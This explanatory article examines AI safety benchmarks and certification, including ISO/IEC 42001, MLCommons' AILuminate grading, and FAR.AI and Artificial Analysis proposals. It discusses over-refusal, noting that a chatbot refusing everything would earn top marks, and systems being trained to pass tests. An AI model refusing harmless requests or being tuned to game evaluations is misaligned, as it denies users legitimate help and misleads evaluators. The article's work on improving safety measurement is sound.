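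Companies can also obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to the think tank CEPA, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private bodies carry out the audits, and Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft have certificates for parts of their AI operations. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so a customer can't learn from it how often a particular chatbot fails. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme meant to fill that gap by connecting such standards with measured performance. Its backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

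### Whether one pass mark can work

A single pass mark would make systems easy to compare. *AILuminate* has an overall grade so that people without technical training can decide whether to buy or release a system. MLCommons cites car crash tests as a precedent. After they were introduced, five-star cars' share of one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86%. A public rating can therefore change what manufacturers build, but the increase doesn't measure how much safer the cars became, since manufacturers could have designed them to do well on the test.

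A pass mark would also make developers more accountable. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. If OpenAI had published its limits beforehand, outsiders could have checked the decision, and they could now check whether the next model met the same limits. A pass mark would do much less if companies could ignore it. The French edition of AILuminate lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose makers either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

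To make it harder for developers to train their models to pass, MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the details of its grader secret. It also forbids training a system to selectively refuse the listed topics, and it can permanently ban developers who break the rules. But testing a commercial model through its API means sending the prompts to its developer. Partly for that reason, the October test covered only models with open weights, so its results leave out Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's commercial GPT models.

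A minimum standard could instead specify the safeguards a developer must have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, proposes a standard consisting of defences that other developers already use. This kind of standard is harder to game by training on prompts, but it sets no limit on how often the defences may fail.

A limit on failures alone also rewards over-refusal. A chatbot that refused everything would earn an Excellent on AILuminate. Maple and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. This removes the reward for refusing everything, but a good result on one measure can still hide a bad result on the other. Setting a separate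 limit for each type of error would prevent that.

An overall pass mark can also hide a serious weakness. AILuminate gives each hazard the same number of prompts. Suppose the reference system fails 4% of the time on every hazard, and another system fails on 20% of the weapons prompts and on nothing else. The second system's overall failure rate is 1.7%, which earns a grade of Very Good, even though its grade for weapons would be Poor.

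Hazard grades solve part of that problem, but they still count every failure on a hazard equally. The October test rates each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale counts as a failure, so an answer that merely excuses a crime affects the grade as much as one that explains how to commit it.

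A pass mark could use the practical-help scale directly and allow far fewer answers that score 2. But people agree less about the separate scales than about whether an answer is a failure. When nine reviewers rated the same 40 answers, their reliability was 0.88 for failure, 0.63 for practical help and 0.54 for treating the behaviour as acceptable. A limit based on severity would come closer to measuring harm, but developers would have better grounds to dispute the result.
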